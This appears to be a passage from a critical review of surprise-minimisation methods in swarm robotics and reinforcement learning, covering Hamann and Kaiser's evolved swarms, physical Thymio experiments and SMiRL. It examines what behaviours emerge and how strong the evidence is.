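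The agents therefore behave as if they prefer to stay about one unit from their neighbours. In the body of the paper, Heins and colleagues describe the agents' expectations as biased and identify η as the point where attraction changes to repulsion. The model contains no explicit rule for approaching or avoiding neighbours, but η functions as a goal.

Other parts of the group's behaviour are less directly built in. The agents line up even though they have no expectation about which way their neighbours should face. When they treat their sensory information as more precise, the group tends to change from directed travel to milling, and at very high precision it is likely to break apart. Heins and colleagues did not write rules for any of this. They excluded trials in which the group fragmented, so their averages for alignment and milling describe only groups that held together.

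In another experiment, groups of 30 agents had to reach a target 10 units away. Some agents were "informed": their models included the distance to the target and an expectation that it would shrink to zero. Groups with more informed agents reached the target more often. The designers gave the group a destination by adding this one expectation to some agents' models.

Heins and colleagues also let agents learn, but only about how smoothly their sensory noise varies over time. This learning made the groups respond more strongly when something disturbed one member. The preferred distance η stayed fixed, although the same learning rule could in principle update it. If it did, an agent that had drifted away from the group could reduce its surprise by expecting larger distances instead of going back. Letting η change would directly test how much the group's cohesion depends on η staying fixed.

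### Do other robots solve the problem?

Hamann and Kaiser reply that other robots make the environment changeable. This challenges premise 3, since a robot surrounded by moving neighbours cannot get constant readings just by staying where it is. Behaviour that makes the readings more predictable can then score higher than spinning on the spot.

The reply is weaker for the swarm as a whole, because all the robots run the same actor and evolution can remove the changes that were supposed to keep them active. Kaiser and Hamann's precautions against passive swarms suggest that the presence of other robots is not enough to prevent passivity. Physical robots can also satisfy the reward by standing still or driving in circles.

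The reply would be stronger for a robot that shares a room with people or with robots running different controllers, because mutations to its own actor would not automatically change how those people or robots move. The robot could score well by learning to predict them or by going somewhere they rarely pass.

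## What do simulated swarms do when only prediction is rewarded?

In the first experiments with minimize surprise, the agents could sense only copies of themselves. Hamann put 20 of them on a ring and varied its length from 5 to 50 units. The agents moved about 0.1 units per step, could pass through each other, and could reverse but not stop. Each had four sensors, two covering the ring to its left and two to its right.

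Hamann carried out 200 evolutionary runs of 30 generations for each of ten ring lengths. He sorted the results by whether the agents travelled and whether they were close together or far apart. All four possible combinations appeared. In aggregation, the agents bunched together and stayed in place. In dispersion, they stayed in place but far apart, reversing repeatedly because they could not stop. In flocking, they travelled in a bunch. In random motion, each agent kept going in one direction and ignored the others.

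Flocking keeps the sensor readings steady because neighbours travelling at the same speed in the same direction stay in the same place relative to the agent. Random motion can keep the readings steady only when agents are crowded together. Hamann's example comes from the shortest ring, where agents were a quarter of a unit apart on average, so most sensors read 1 wherever an agent went.

Prediction was least accurate at medium density, on the ring 25 units long. Kaiser writes that behaviour also varied with density, with more aggregation on crowded rings, more dispersion on sparse ones, and flocking in between. *Evolving Prediction Machines* illustrates each behaviour with a single run, so it doesn't show how often each one emerges.

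Kaiser also describes a follow-up in which Borkowski and Hamann moved the agents from a ring to a plane. Under the same reward, agents with two sensors at the front dispersed by driving in circles, while agents with four sensors around the body dispersed and stopped.

### A hundred robots on a grid

In Kaiser's grid world, 100 robots with 14 sensors each could form more complicated shapes, and these could be counted properly. The side of the grid ranged from 11 to 30 cells, so the robots filled 83% of the smallest grid and 11% of the largest. With 50 evolutionary runs at each of the 20 sizes, there were 1,000 runs in total.

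A program labelled the best swarm from each run by comparing the robots' final positions with nine patterns and choosing the pattern that included the most robots. Solution quality is the percentage of robots in that pattern. Kaiser listed the nine patterns after looking at early results and does not guarantee that the list is complete.

| Pattern | Arrangement | How the robots hold their places |
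|---|---|---|
| Lines | Three or more robots in a row, with the end robots facing inwards | Driving against the robot ahead |
| Pairs | Two robots facing each other | Driving against each other |
| Swirls | Four robots in a two-by-two block, each facing the next | Driving against the next robot |
| Aggregation | One dense crowd | Mostly driving against neighbours |
| Clustering | Several separate crowds | Mostly driving against neighbours |
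| Loose grouping | Several crowds that touch | Mostly driving against neighbours |
| Squares | A robot on every second cell in both directions | Turning on the spot |
| Triangular lattice | Robots on alternate cells, like the black squares of a chessboard | Turning on the spot |
| Random dispersion | Robots spread out irregularly, with few or no close neighbours | Turning on the spot, or driving around and avoiding others |

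A robot that drives against a neighbour gets steady readings only while the robots around it also hold still. The robots at the ends of a line therefore have to face inwards. If one faced outwards, it would drive off and no longer block the robot behind it. Lines that run all the way around the grid avoid this problem because they have no ends. Kaiser and Hamann found such lines in a fifth of the runs that formed lines on the 15-by-15 grid.

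It is harder for a robot to keep its readings steady while turning. The three-by-five block of cells in view turns with it, so the readings stay constant only if the surroundings look the same in all four directions. This happens in a chessboard pattern, where the same six of the 14 cells are occupied whichever way the robot faces. The readings also stay nearly constant when a robot has very few neighbours, because most of the cells in view are empty in every direction.

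Kaiser and Hamann checked this explanation by recording how often robots chose to drive forward and how often they actually moved. These are their averages for two of the grids, with movement measured near the end of each run:

| Grid and pattern | Runs | Robots in pattern | Fitness | Tried to move | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15: clustering | 44% | 93% | 0.701 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 15 by 15: lines | 20% | 50% | 0.708 | 85% | 1.9% |
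| 15 by 15: loose grouping | 16% | 96% | 0.700 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 15 by 15: aggregation | 12% | 97% | 0.695 | 87% | 1.0% |
| 15 by 15: triangular lattice | 6% | 65% | 0.751 | 5% | 3.0% |
| 15 by 15: pairs | 2% | 30% | 0.707 | 82% | 2.0% |
| 20 by 20: random dispersion | 42% | 62% | 0.779 | 13% | 7.4% |
| 20 by 20: pairs | 27% | 62% | 0.821 | 89% | 4.3% |
| 20 by 20: lines | 25% | 66% | 0.833 | 97% | 1.7% |
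| 20 by 20: clustering | 6% | 65% | 0.734 | 98% | 2.1% |

Robots in the clusters tried to drive forward on about nine steps in ten but moved on fewer than one step in a hundred. Almost all robots had stopped changing cells by about step 150 of 500 at the latest, so the swarms spent most of each trial in a finished pattern. The exception was random dispersion, where robots in some swarms kept driving around and avoiding each other until the end.

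### How density changes the mix

On the two smallest grids, the robots barely had room to move, and only aggregation and loose grouping emerged. The 16-by-16 grid produced the greatest variety, with seven of the nine patterns, and the 15-by-15 grid produced six. As the grids got larger still, pairs, lines and then dispersion became the main patterns. Squares, triangular lattices and swirls were rare at every size, probably because they need four to nine robots in exact positions.

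Prediction was again hardest at medium density. The median best fitness was lowest on the 15-by-15 grid (0.71) and highest on the 29-by-29 grid (0.93). Kaiser suggests that this difficulty may cause the variety. At medium density, the swarm cannot predict well until it has arranged itself into a regular pattern.

Some of these labels have low thresholds. The line runs on the 15-by-15 grid had on average only half their robots in lines, and the one run labelled "pairs" had 30% of its robots in pairs. On very dense or very sparse grids, a swarm can qualify for its label without doing anything. Kaiser notes that most robots on the 11-by-11 grid are in a crowd by default. For random dispersion, Kaiser and Hamann counted a robot as dispersed if at most one of the eight cells around it was occupied. If 100 robots were placed at random on a 30-by-30 grid and never moved, about 78% of them would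 meet this condition. On a 20-by-20 grid about 37% would, so the 62% that the evolved swarms reached there shows that they spread out.

The choice of sensors also affected how varied the behaviours were. Before the main experiments, Kaiser and Hamann compared three sensor layouts in 20 runs each. On the 20-by-20 grid, robots with six forward-facing sensors formed only lines (65% of runs) and pairs (35%). With eight sensors covering the cells immediately around the robot, 75% of runs ended in random dispersion and none in lines. The 14-sensor layout gave a more even mix of four patterns. They chose it for the main experiments because it produced variety on both grids, so the range of behaviours in those experiments is partly a result of that choice.

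### Comparison with a constant forecast

Robots that spin where they land and always make the best constant forecast provide a baseline for these scores.

| Grid | Constant forecast | Median best fitness after evolution | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | 0.56 | 0.71 | about a third |
| 20 by 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | about a fifth |
| 29 by 29 | 0.88 | 0.93 | about two fifths |

The evolved scores are each swarm's worst of ten trials, while the constant forecast's score is an average, so the real gaps between them are slightly larger. Most of the difference in fitness between the grids comes from density. The constant forecast does worst, at 0.51, on a 14-by-14 grid, where about half the cells are full, and the evolved swarms did worst on a grid of nearly the same size.

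The swarms improved on the constant forecast mainly by arranging themselves to match their predictions, which Kaiser reports stayed nearly the same for all 14 sensors throughout a run. The match was not always exact. Robots in a square lattice have one neighbour two cells ahead and another two cells behind, but most of the swarms that formed squares predicted no neighbours at all. This prediction is wrong for only two of the 14 sensors, and the error evidently often persisted through evolution.

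Evolution did not reliably find the most predictable behaviour either. On the 15-by-15 grid, triangular lattices had the highest average fitness (0.751) but emerged in only 6% of runs, while clustering averaged 0.701 and emerged in 44%. On the 20-by-20 grid, lines were the most predictable pattern, but random dispersion was the most common. The three runs on the larger grid that ended in clusters averaged 0.734, no better than robots that spin on the spot and predict "empty". A pattern's frequency seems to depend at least as much on how easily the search reaches it as on its fitness.

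The dark-room argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to these robots, because it assumes an agent that finds the best way to minimise surprise, whereas a search of 100 generations often stops at one that is merely good. That can preserve some variety, but the designer can't control which behaviour the search stops at.

### Does evolution do the work?

If the geometry of the grid and the rule against sharing cells are enough to produce patterns, random networks should produce them too. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* tests this with two sets of controllers that never evolved. For the first set, Kaiser and Hamann generated 50 random actor-predictor pairs for each grid size. For the second, they generated 5,000 random pairs, kept the one that predicted best, and repeated this 50 times. An evolutionary run also evaluates 5,000 candidates, so the second comparison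 gives random search the same number of evaluations.

Evolution improved prediction, as intended. Evolved pairs predicted significantly better than both sets on every grid, and the best of 5,000 random pairs predicted better than an unselected pair.

The evidence that evolution improved the patterns is weaker. The evolved swarms had more robots in their main pattern than the unselected ones at every size except 11 by 11, where crowding leaves little room for improvement. But they were significantly better than the best of 5,000 only on grids with sides of 19 or more. On smaller grids, evolution raised prediction accuracy without detectably improving the patterns. The extra accuracy may have come from predictors that fitted the patterns more closely, or from swarms that settled sooner.

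The mix of patterns differed significantly between evolution and selected random search on only two of the 20 grids, those with sides of 12 and 20. The unselected controllers produced a different mix from the evolved ones on every grid except the smallest.

These comparisons suggest that selecting for prediction accuracy largely determines which kinds of pattern appear, and that a single round of selection is nearly enough to do this. Selection over further generations makes the predictions more accurate and, when there is plenty of space, brings more robots into the pattern. A designer who wants only a rough catalogue of what a swarm can do at a given density could get much of it by generating random controllers and keeping the ones that predict best.

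With 50 runs in each group and a correction for multiple comparisons, the tests could easily miss moderate differences on a single grid. Kaiser and Hamann did find some differences when they pooled all the grid sizes. Lines, pairs and squares were more common in the evolved swarms than in the other two groups, while random dispersion was most common in the selected random swarms. Lines and pairs need robots to stop in the right place facing the right way, so they plausibly benefit from repeated small corrections. But swirls also need exact positions, and they were equally rare in all three groups.

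Kaiser and Hamann conclude that the method outperforms random search. This is clearly true of prediction accuracy, and also of pattern quality on the larger grids. The evidence suggests a much smaller advantage in the variety of patterns, which is the method's main attraction as a tool for exploration. Kaiser notes that on sparse grids the random controllers produced at least as much variety, although with fewer robots in each pattern. How the method compares with novelty search, which looks for variety directly, is a separate question.

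### Evolution with unreliable sensors

In the main experiments, sensor readings were always correct. Kaiser and Hamann repeated these experiments on the 15-by-15 and 20-by-20 grids, flipping each sensor reading with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%. They did 20 runs at each noise level, and the swarms evolved with the noise from the start.

On the larger grid, noise removed nearly all the variety in behaviour. Without noise, 40% of the runs ended in random dispersion and half in pairs or lines. At 5% noise, random dispersion rose to 80% and pairs disappeared. At 10%, lines disappeared too, and at 15% every run ended in random dispersion. On the smaller grid, aggregation rose with noise from 10% of runs to about half, and lines fell from 15% to none, but the overall change in the mix of behaviours was not statistically significant.

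The surviving patterns tolerate mistakes. If a robot in a pair wrongly reads the cell ahead as empty, its controller may make it turn, which breaks up the pair. A robot in the middle of a crowd can make the same mistake and still be unable to move away. A dispersed robot can turn or move one cell without changing much for itself or the other robots.

Median fitness on the larger grid fell from 0.805 without noise to 0.699 at 15%. Most of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a forecast matches the true state of a cell with probability m, and the sensor gives the wrong reading with probability e, the forecast matches the reading with probability

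m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e

With m = 0.805 and e = 0.15, this is 0.71, so the noise alone accounts for nearly all of the loss. The same formula gives about 0.68 for the constant forecast. At this noise level, the evolved swarms were therefore only about 0.02 ahead of robots that spin in place.

On the smaller grid, 5% noise should have lowered the swarms' fitness from 0.698 to about 0.68, but it rose to 0.724. The move towards aggregation may have made up for the noise, though with 20 runs per level some of the difference could be chance.

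On the larger grid, swarms formed lines in 22.5% of runs with perfect sensors, but in none once a tenth of the readings were wrong. Kaiser and Hamann describe the method as robust because evolution adapts to noise by selecting behaviours that survive it. This fits the results for prediction accuracy, but the swarms adapted by no longer forming lines, so the method was not robust for a user who needed them.

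### Repair after damage

In another test, Kaiser and Hamann damaged finished patterns without changing the controllers. They used two evolved swarms from the 15-by-15 grid, one that formed lines and one that formed a triangular lattice. In each run, they cleared one of three areas of the pattern, either by removing the robots in it or by scattering them elsewhere on the grid, and then let the swarm run for another 500 steps.

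The line swarm recovered well. Before the damage, 82% of its robots were in lines. Removing 17 robots cut this to 49%, but it rose to 90% by the end of the run. Removing 12 robots left 69% in lines, and the share recovered to about 80%. When Kaiser and Hamann scattered the robots instead of removing them, the damage spread because some landed in the middle of intact lines. In the worst case, only 32% of robots were still in lines, but the share recovered to an average of 84% across 20 repeat runs.

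The lattice swarm recovered less well when it lost robots. A chessboard pattern across the whole grid takes 112 robots, and the swarm started with only 100. After it lost 13 or 15 of them, the share of robots in the lattice fell slightly over the following 500 steps. After it lost eight, the share rose from 66% to 76%. When the robots were only scattered, the lattice re-formed each time, with the share rising from as little as 16% to 78%.

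Kaiser and Hamann also measured similarity, the share of the original 100 places that robots occupied again at the end. For lines, a robot also had to face the same way. A line swarm that restarted from random positions scored only 0.10, while line swarms that lost robots scored 0.57 to 0.76, which shows that much of the old pattern was still there. The measure is much less informative for the lattice, where headings did not count. A hundred robots scattered at random would occupy 44 of the original places. The 87 robots left after the first removal would occupy about 39, which matches the measured similarity of 0.39. That swarm still had a lattice, but there is no sign that it had restored the old one.

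Neither swarm needs a special ability to repair itself. The controllers respond to local gaps and neighbours as they did when they first built the pattern from random positions, and a damaged pattern is a better starting point than those positions. Any behaviour that forms reliably from a random start can also repair damage this way. The test covered only two swarms, so it is less clear how widely the result applies. The line swarm was also far from typical, with 82% of its robots in lines compared with an average of 50% for line runs on that grid.

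### Reuse at other densities

Evolution tunes each pair of networks to one density, but a real swarm may spread out or lose members. To see how much this matters, Kaiser and Hamann ran the 50 best pairs from the 16-by-16 grid, without further evolution, on every grid size from 11-by-11 to 30-by-30.

The mix of patterns did not change significantly across grids with sides from 13 to 24. About half of the pairs formed the same pattern, or a closely related one, at every size from 13 to 30. The other half did so only at some densities, and otherwise mostly crowded together on the smaller grids and dispersed randomly on the larger ones. So some controllers seem to have evolved a way of building a pattern, while the patterns of others depended partly on the density.

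On grids with sides of 18 and 19, swarms that had evolved there under selection for prediction predicted their sensors significantly better than the transferred swarms, but had significantly fewer robots in their main pattern. On grids with sides of 25 or more, the swarms that had evolved there did better on both measures.

The transferred swarm is the better choice at those two sizes for a user who wants the pattern. Its poorer predictions do no harm because the actor doesn't use the predictor's output once evolution has finished. A user can then delete the predictor without changing the robots' behaviour. Transfer can also produce patterns that evolution rarely finds at a given density. For example, lines hardly ever evolve on a 30-by-30 grid, but some controllers evolved on the 16-by-16 grid form them on the larger one.

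## Does it work on physical robots?

One run in Kaiser's grid world takes about 50,000 trials, which would wear out physical robots. Evolving a controller in simulation and copying it to a robot avoids the wear, but simulated motors and sensors never quite match real ones. This mismatch, called the reality gap, can make a controller fail. Kaiser therefore ran evolution on the robots themselves, with far fewer trials. Prediction accuracy rose within about 80 minutes, but most of the evolved swarms stood still, turned on the spot or drove in circles.

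### One parent and one offspring

Kaiser used Thymio II robots and gave each one a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with Wi-Fi. One extra robot coordinated the evolution from outside the arena. It sent the same genome to every robot in the swarm, waited while they ran it for 10 seconds, collected their scores and chose the next genome. If the coordinator fails, evolution stops. *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* describes a more independent arrangement, in which every robot runs its own evolutionary algorithm.

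The coordinator keeps only one genome, the current best. In most trials it tests a mutated copy and keeps whichever of the two has the higher fitness. One time in five, it retests the current best instead. Montanier and Bredeche (2009), in *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics*, explain that retesting is necessary because nobody repositions the robots between trials. Each trial starts where the last one ended, so a poor controller can score well by luck if it starts in a good place.

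When a genome is retested, Montanier and Bredeche replace the old score with the new one. Kaiser combines them, giving the new score a weight of 0.2 and the old one 0.8. If a genome scored 0.95 by luck but averages 0.80, its score would drop to about 0.92 after one retest and 0.85 after five. Five retests take about 25 trials. Battery life limited the physical runs to 400 trials, so each run tested only about 320 mutated copies.

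Starting each trial where the last one ended may also favour passive behaviour. Suppose the current best genome has left all the robots parked at the edge of the arena. A mutated copy that keeps them there gets constant readings from the first step, while one that makes them drive off has to predict changing readings for most of its 10 seconds. Montanier and Bredeche gave each new controller a recovery period that did not count towards its score, but Kaiser describes none. Montanier and Bredeche also found that a search with one parent can stall. In one run, the same genome stayed the best from trial 180 to trial 538. They added a rule that restarts the search from a random genome, but Kaiser's procedure has no such rule.

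### Ten robots in an empty arena

In the first experiment, ten robots shared a square, carpeted arena. Each had seven infrared sensors that detected other robots up to about 10 cm away, and two that measured the light reflected from the floor, which changed at the arena's edge. The actor set the speeds of the two wheels, and the predictor forecast all nine readings. Kaiser also added a safety layer of fixed rules that could override the actor. It stopped a robot that was driving roughly straight if the robot detected the arena's edge or another robot in its path, but always allowed turning on the spot.

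Kaiser first tested this in a realistic simulator called Webots, with 20 evolutionary runs for each of five arena sizes and 20 random controllers per size for comparison. Eight physical runs followed in each of three arena sizes. The table gives the median fitness:

| Side of arena | Evolved, simulated | Random, simulated | Evolved, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.92 | 0.58 | not tested |
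| 0.8 m | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 m | 0.92 | 0.53 | not tested |
| 1.0 m | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 m | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

A predictor can produce the whole of the large gap between evolved and random controllers without any help from the actor. When a robot is alone on the carpet, its seven proximity sensors read about 0 and its two floor sensors about 0.2. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for everything, roughly what an untrained network tends to do, scores 0.54. One that outputs 0 for everything scores 0.96, more than any median in the table. The random controllers are therefore a weak baseline for fitness, and Kaiser did not repeat the stronger test from the grid world, which used the best of 5,000 random pairs.

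The robots' movements are the evidence that selection changed the actors. Kaiser tested each simulated swarm for 100 seconds and classified it by how much the robots turned in the last 50 seconds and how close together they were. Evolved swarms mostly stopped in groups, stopped far apart, or spun on the spot far apart. In most runs the robots covered less than a metre in those 50 seconds, although they could have covered 6.3 metres at full speed.

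Selection for prediction accuracy made the swarms more uniform. Random controllers more often produced swarms that Kaiser calls "diverse", and in most of these, some robots had stopped while others were circling. Such a swarm is hardly more useful than one in which every robot has stopped, but it is harder to predict because one predictor has to suit robots that are doing different things.

### How the safety layer became a parking brake

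The evolved robots usually stopped because the safety layer halted them, although an actor can also stop a robot by setting both wheel speeds to zero. In the swarms that stopped far apart, the robots drove to different parts of the arena's edge, and the layer halted them there. In most of the grouped swarms, it halted them when they drove up to each other. The fitness calculation continued as normal while robots were halted, and a halted robot in a halted swarm gets constant sensor readings.

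This is the same trick as driving against a neighbour in the grid world, except that the obstacle is a rule meant to protect the motors. Evolution is probably also more likely to produce it than a true stop, since many wheel speeds will take a robot to the edge and only one pair keeps it still. Kaiser thinks the safety layer probably had a huge influence on the behaviours but left a detailed test for later.

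The forecasts did not need to be very accurate either. In one simulated swarm that stayed still at the edge, the predictor seemed to have swapped its forecasts for the left and right floor sensors. Kaiser suggests this happened because the robots had met the edge on the other side during evolution. The swarm could still score highly because the two readings were close together and each sensor contributed only a ninth of the fitness.

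The physical swarms mostly did the same three things as the simulated ones. The exception was the smallest arena, where four of the eight runs ended in the "diverse" category. Kaiser suspects that crowding and real-world noise together made steady behaviours harder to evolve.

Fitness was also lower on the physical robots, by 0.07 in the smallest arena and 0.01 in the largest. The hardware may explain some of this, but the simulated runs also had 1,000 trials instead of 400, and their predictors predicted only 10 milliseconds ahead instead of 100. At full speed, a robot moves about 1.3 mm in 10 milliseconds and 1.3 cm in 100, so prediction was harder on the physical robots. Kaiser also had no exact record of the physical robots' movements, so the turning figures are estimates from the motor commands, and Kaiser counted the groups by hand from video.

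### Four robots and a floor full of blocks

Robots in an empty arena have nothing useful to do, so the second experiment gave them blocks to push. Kaiser fitted four robots with bulldozer blades made of Lego and scattered wooden cubes 2.5 cm wide around the arena, at about 55 or 220 per square metre. The cubes were too low for the proximity sensors, so a robot could detect them only by pushing them, which its force sensor registered.

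The safety layer was different too. It made robots turn at the edge instead of stopping them, steered them away from nearby obstacles, and turned them away from any load heavier than about ten blocks. It stopped a robot only after nine seconds of continuous reversing.

In simulation, median fitness was 0.99 under even lighting and 0.97 in an arena with a light gradient, compared with at most 0.60 for random controllers. Most of the evolved robots turned on the spot or drove in small circles. Others reversed until the safety layer stopped them. In a few runs the robots followed each other in a ring, each detecting the robot ahead.

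Some swarms did push blocks. Their robots drove until the safety layer turned them at the edge, then set off in a new direction and pushed whatever was in the way. This usually cleared the arena when there were few blocks, but left small clusters when there were many, probably because the safety layer turned robots away once their load got too heavy. So the layer that let robots park in the first experiment helped them push blocks in the second, though the reward did not specify either behaviour.

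Kaiser, Lang and colleagues (2021) conclude in *An Innate Motivation to Tidy Your Room* that the method "works effectively on Thymio II robots in an area cleaning scenario". Kaiser's thesis likewise describes the robots as having an innate motivation to clear blocks away, because this simplifies their predictions. This explanation has some merit, since a robot driving around an empty floor has a steadier force reading than one that keeps hitting blocks.

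But a robot that circles in one spot gets an equally steady reading and needs to clear no more than that spot. Most of the evolved robots circled this way. Random controllers also pushed blocks, sometimes while driving in large circles, so pushing does not require selection for prediction. The results support the narrower claim that clearing the floor is one of several ways to score well when robots are already driving around.

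### Could the predictors learn a changing signal?

Kaiser added the light gradient to make trivial forecasts less successful. A lamp hung above the centre of the simulated arena, so the light faded towards the edges, and each robot had two light sensors. A robot driving in a circle moved towards and away from the lamp on every lap, which made its light readings rise and fall in a way no constant forecast could match.

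In a few runs, the predictor learned the oscillation well, which is some of the best evidence in these experiments that the networks can do more than repeat a fixed value. In most runs, the forecasts rose and fell roughly with the light but were consistently too high or too low.

One possible reason is that accuracy on the light sensors added little to fitness, since they were only two of 12 sensors. If their readings differed from the best constant forecast by 0.1 on average, predicting them perfectly would raise total fitness by less than 0.02. Kaiser tested this explanation with 20 more runs in which the predictor forecast only light and force, so that light counted for two thirds of the score, but the forecasts were still inaccurate.

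The robots' location better explained the drop in fitness. The designers had added an oscillating light signal that was hard to predict, but during evolution the robots often moved to the edges of the arena, where the light was dim and varied little, so they had little oscillation to learn. Kaiser then moved them back to the centre for the final test, where their forecasts no longer matched their sensor readings. When Kaiser ran the final test without moving the robots or the blocks, fitness no longer dropped significantly.

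The light gradient did help in one way, as evolved swarms pushed blocks more often under it than under even lighting, at both block densities. Kaiser attributes this to circling no longer giving perfectly steady readings, which reduced its advantage over driving around.

### The blocks in the physical arena

Kaiser ran the block experiment on physical robots under even lighting, eight times at each block density. Median fitness was 0.97 with few blocks and 0.94 with many. By the end, the robots were reversing in three of the 16 runs, driving randomly around the arena in three, and circling in the other ten.

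In the final tests of the 16 runs, no robot pushed a block. The robots that circled were in areas that were already clear, and the three swarms that drove around were in arenas with no blocks left. The blocks had gone during the earlier trials.

This could mean that evolution favoured genomes that cleared the floor, but it could also happen without any such preference. Every genome the robots tried, including those the coordinator then rejected, could push blocks for its 10 seconds. The robots could push blocks out of the arena but not pull them back in, so the floor could only get emptier over 400 trials. Running 400 random genomes in a row and counting the blocks left at the end would distinguish the two explanations.

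Kaiser instead concludes from the same result that the robots change their environment and then adapt to those changes. The simulated light experiment supports this well. It also means that a controller evolved on an almost empty floor may not be able to clear a full one.

### How much can so few runs show?

The physical runs show that the method works on real hardware in a technical sense. The robots evaluated their own networks, the coordinator selected among them, and fitness rose without the simplifications of a simulator. The runs also show that parking and circling are not just artefacts of the grid world.

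The physical runs are much weaker evidence of how often each behaviour emerges. Ten circling swarms out of 16 are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 85%, and four "diverse" runs out of eight in the smallest arena with one between 16% and 84%. If one run in ten produced block pushing, a series of eight runs would miss it about 43% of the time, and a series of 16 about 19% of the time. Kaiser also ran no random controllers on the physical robots, so there is no direct evidence of what selection added there.

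More physical results may be coming. The University of Konstanz's *Minimize Surprise* page still refers to "first multi-robot experiments on real robots". Konstanz's Centre for the Advanced Study of Collective Behaviour plans tests with 5 to 15 robots for a project on dividing up work, described in its *Division of labour in robot swarms with minimize surprise*. Leopardi, a doctoral researcher there, announced in June 2025 that a visiting student would set up and run experiments on TurtleBot 4 robots.

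The results published since then come from simulation and use a different reward. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) evolved simulated TurtleBots to carry objects to a nest and scored them by the number of objects delivered. Each run that evolved a robot to do the whole task took about 10 days on a desktop computer, and they did only three runs per behaviour. Kaiser's physical runs took only about 80 minutes each, but they tested far fewer genomes and gave each one much less time. Fifty such runs in one arena, as many as Kaiser did for each grid size, would take about 67 hours, plus time for charging and repairs.

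## Does minimising surprise teach useful skills in reinforcement learning?

An evolutionary algorithm gives each candidate one score for a whole trial, which is one reason the robots needed so many trials. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead gets a reward after every action. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time.

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents with a reward for avoiding surprise. Without any reward for the task, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling. These skills are much more active than the parking and circling of Kaiser's physical robots. Most of the difference comes from the *SMiRL* environments, which soon became less orderly if an agent did nothing or failed.

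### A reward for familiar states

SMiRL works in episodes, such as 500 steps of a game. During each episode, the agent fits a density model to the states it has seen so far. The model gives high probabilities to states like those in its record and low probabilities to states unlike them. Each step has four parts:

1. The agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state.
2. The agent receives the log-probability of that state as its reward, calculated with the model as it was before the state arrived.
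3. The agent adds the state to its record and refits the model.
4. The policy chooses the next action from the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far.

The reward at step t is therefore

r(t) = log p(s | θ)

where s is the new state and θ stands for the model's parameters after step t − 1. This is surprisal with the sign reversed. At the end of the episode the agent clears the record but keeps its policy.

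The density model can be simple. In Tetris, it stores only how often each cell of the board has been full. For the humanoid, it stores the average and spread of each joint's rotation and each body part's speed. Berseth and colleagues also tried compressing the states with a neural network first, which sped up learning on three of the tasks.

The policy needs the model's parameters because the same state can earn different rewards at different times. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that stands outside in changing weather and can build a shelter. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of weather, and the model starts with one imaginary observation of each kind and one of the shelter. After 20 steps outside, the first step in the shelter has a probability of 1/31 and earns a reward of −3.4, compared with about −2.3 for another step outside. By the fourth step in the shelter,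 the reward is higher than it was outside, and by the hundredth it is −0.3. A policy that received only the current state could not distinguish an unfamiliar shelter from a familiar one. With the parameters and the step count, it can learn to accept some initial surprise in order to reach a more familiar situation.

### Familiar states and predictable ones

The minimize surprise approach rewards a correct forecast of the next sensor reading, while SMiRL rewards states that have been common so far. The two can rank the same experiences in opposite orders.

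Suppose one lamp alternates between on and off, and another is on in 95% of steps and goes off at random. A good next-step predictor is always right about the alternating lamp and right about the random one 95% of the time. SMiRL's model learns only that the alternating lamp is on half the time, so every step gives a reward of ln 0.5, or −0.69, however long the pattern continues. The random lamp gives an average reward of −0.20, so SMiRL favours it even though it is harder to predict.

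SMiRL would penalise a robot that patrols a fixed loop, because the robot spreads its time over many places. SMiRL therefore has an even stronger bias than the swarm method towards keeping things as they are. An agent trained with SMiRL learns an active skill only if it must act to keep things as they are.

### Tetris, Doom, falls and a haunted house

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with an "oracle" agent trained on the real task reward, and with ICM and RND, two methods that reward agents for reaching surprising or novel states. They ran the Tetris and Doom experiments with six random seeds and the humanoid experiments with 12.

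The Tetris board was only 4 by 10 cells, and each piece had three squares. The oracle received −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent, which was rewarded for avoiding surprise, played almost perfectly and no longer lost, matching the oracle. The novelty-seeking agents got worse during training because they got more reward for building new patterns of blocks than for clearing rows. SMiRL may have done so well partly because its reward changes with every move, while the oracle's changes only when it loses.

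In two Doom scenarios, enemies threw fireballs at the agent, and success meant taking less damage. SMiRL agents learned to dodge, and the novelty-seeking agents again got worse with training.

SMiRL reduced the humanoid's falls in three tests. In the first, the humanoid slid towards the edge of a cliff and learned to brace itself against the ground. In the second, it stood on a platform moving backwards at 1 metre per second and learned to jump forward. In the third, it stood on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. The novelty-seeking methods taught the humanoid to jump off the cliff and the pedestal.

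SMiRL alone did not produce a good walking gait for the moving platform. When Berseth and colleagues added a curiosity bonus, the gait improved and the humanoid stayed on the platform longer. The bonus made no difference at the cliff or on the pedestal, where SMiRL already did well.

The bonus mattered more in a maze called HauntedHouse. Enemies chase the agent, which can escape through doors to a room they cannot enter. The doors' locations change each episode. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. With a bonus for rarely visited locations, the agent learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

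The rewards for novelty and familiarity don't cancel out because they use different records. The novelty bonus compares a location with everywhere the agent has been in training, so it fades as the agent explores the maze. SMiRL compares a state only with earlier states in the current episode, so the safe room can become familiar again in each episode.

### How far do the environments supply the task?

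Berseth and colleagues say SMiRL suits unstable environments, where unexpected events disrupt the agent even if it does nothing. The agent must keep acting to stay within a narrow range of states. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling whether or not the player places them well. Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is more like this than the usual benchmarks are, since little happens in those until the agent acts.

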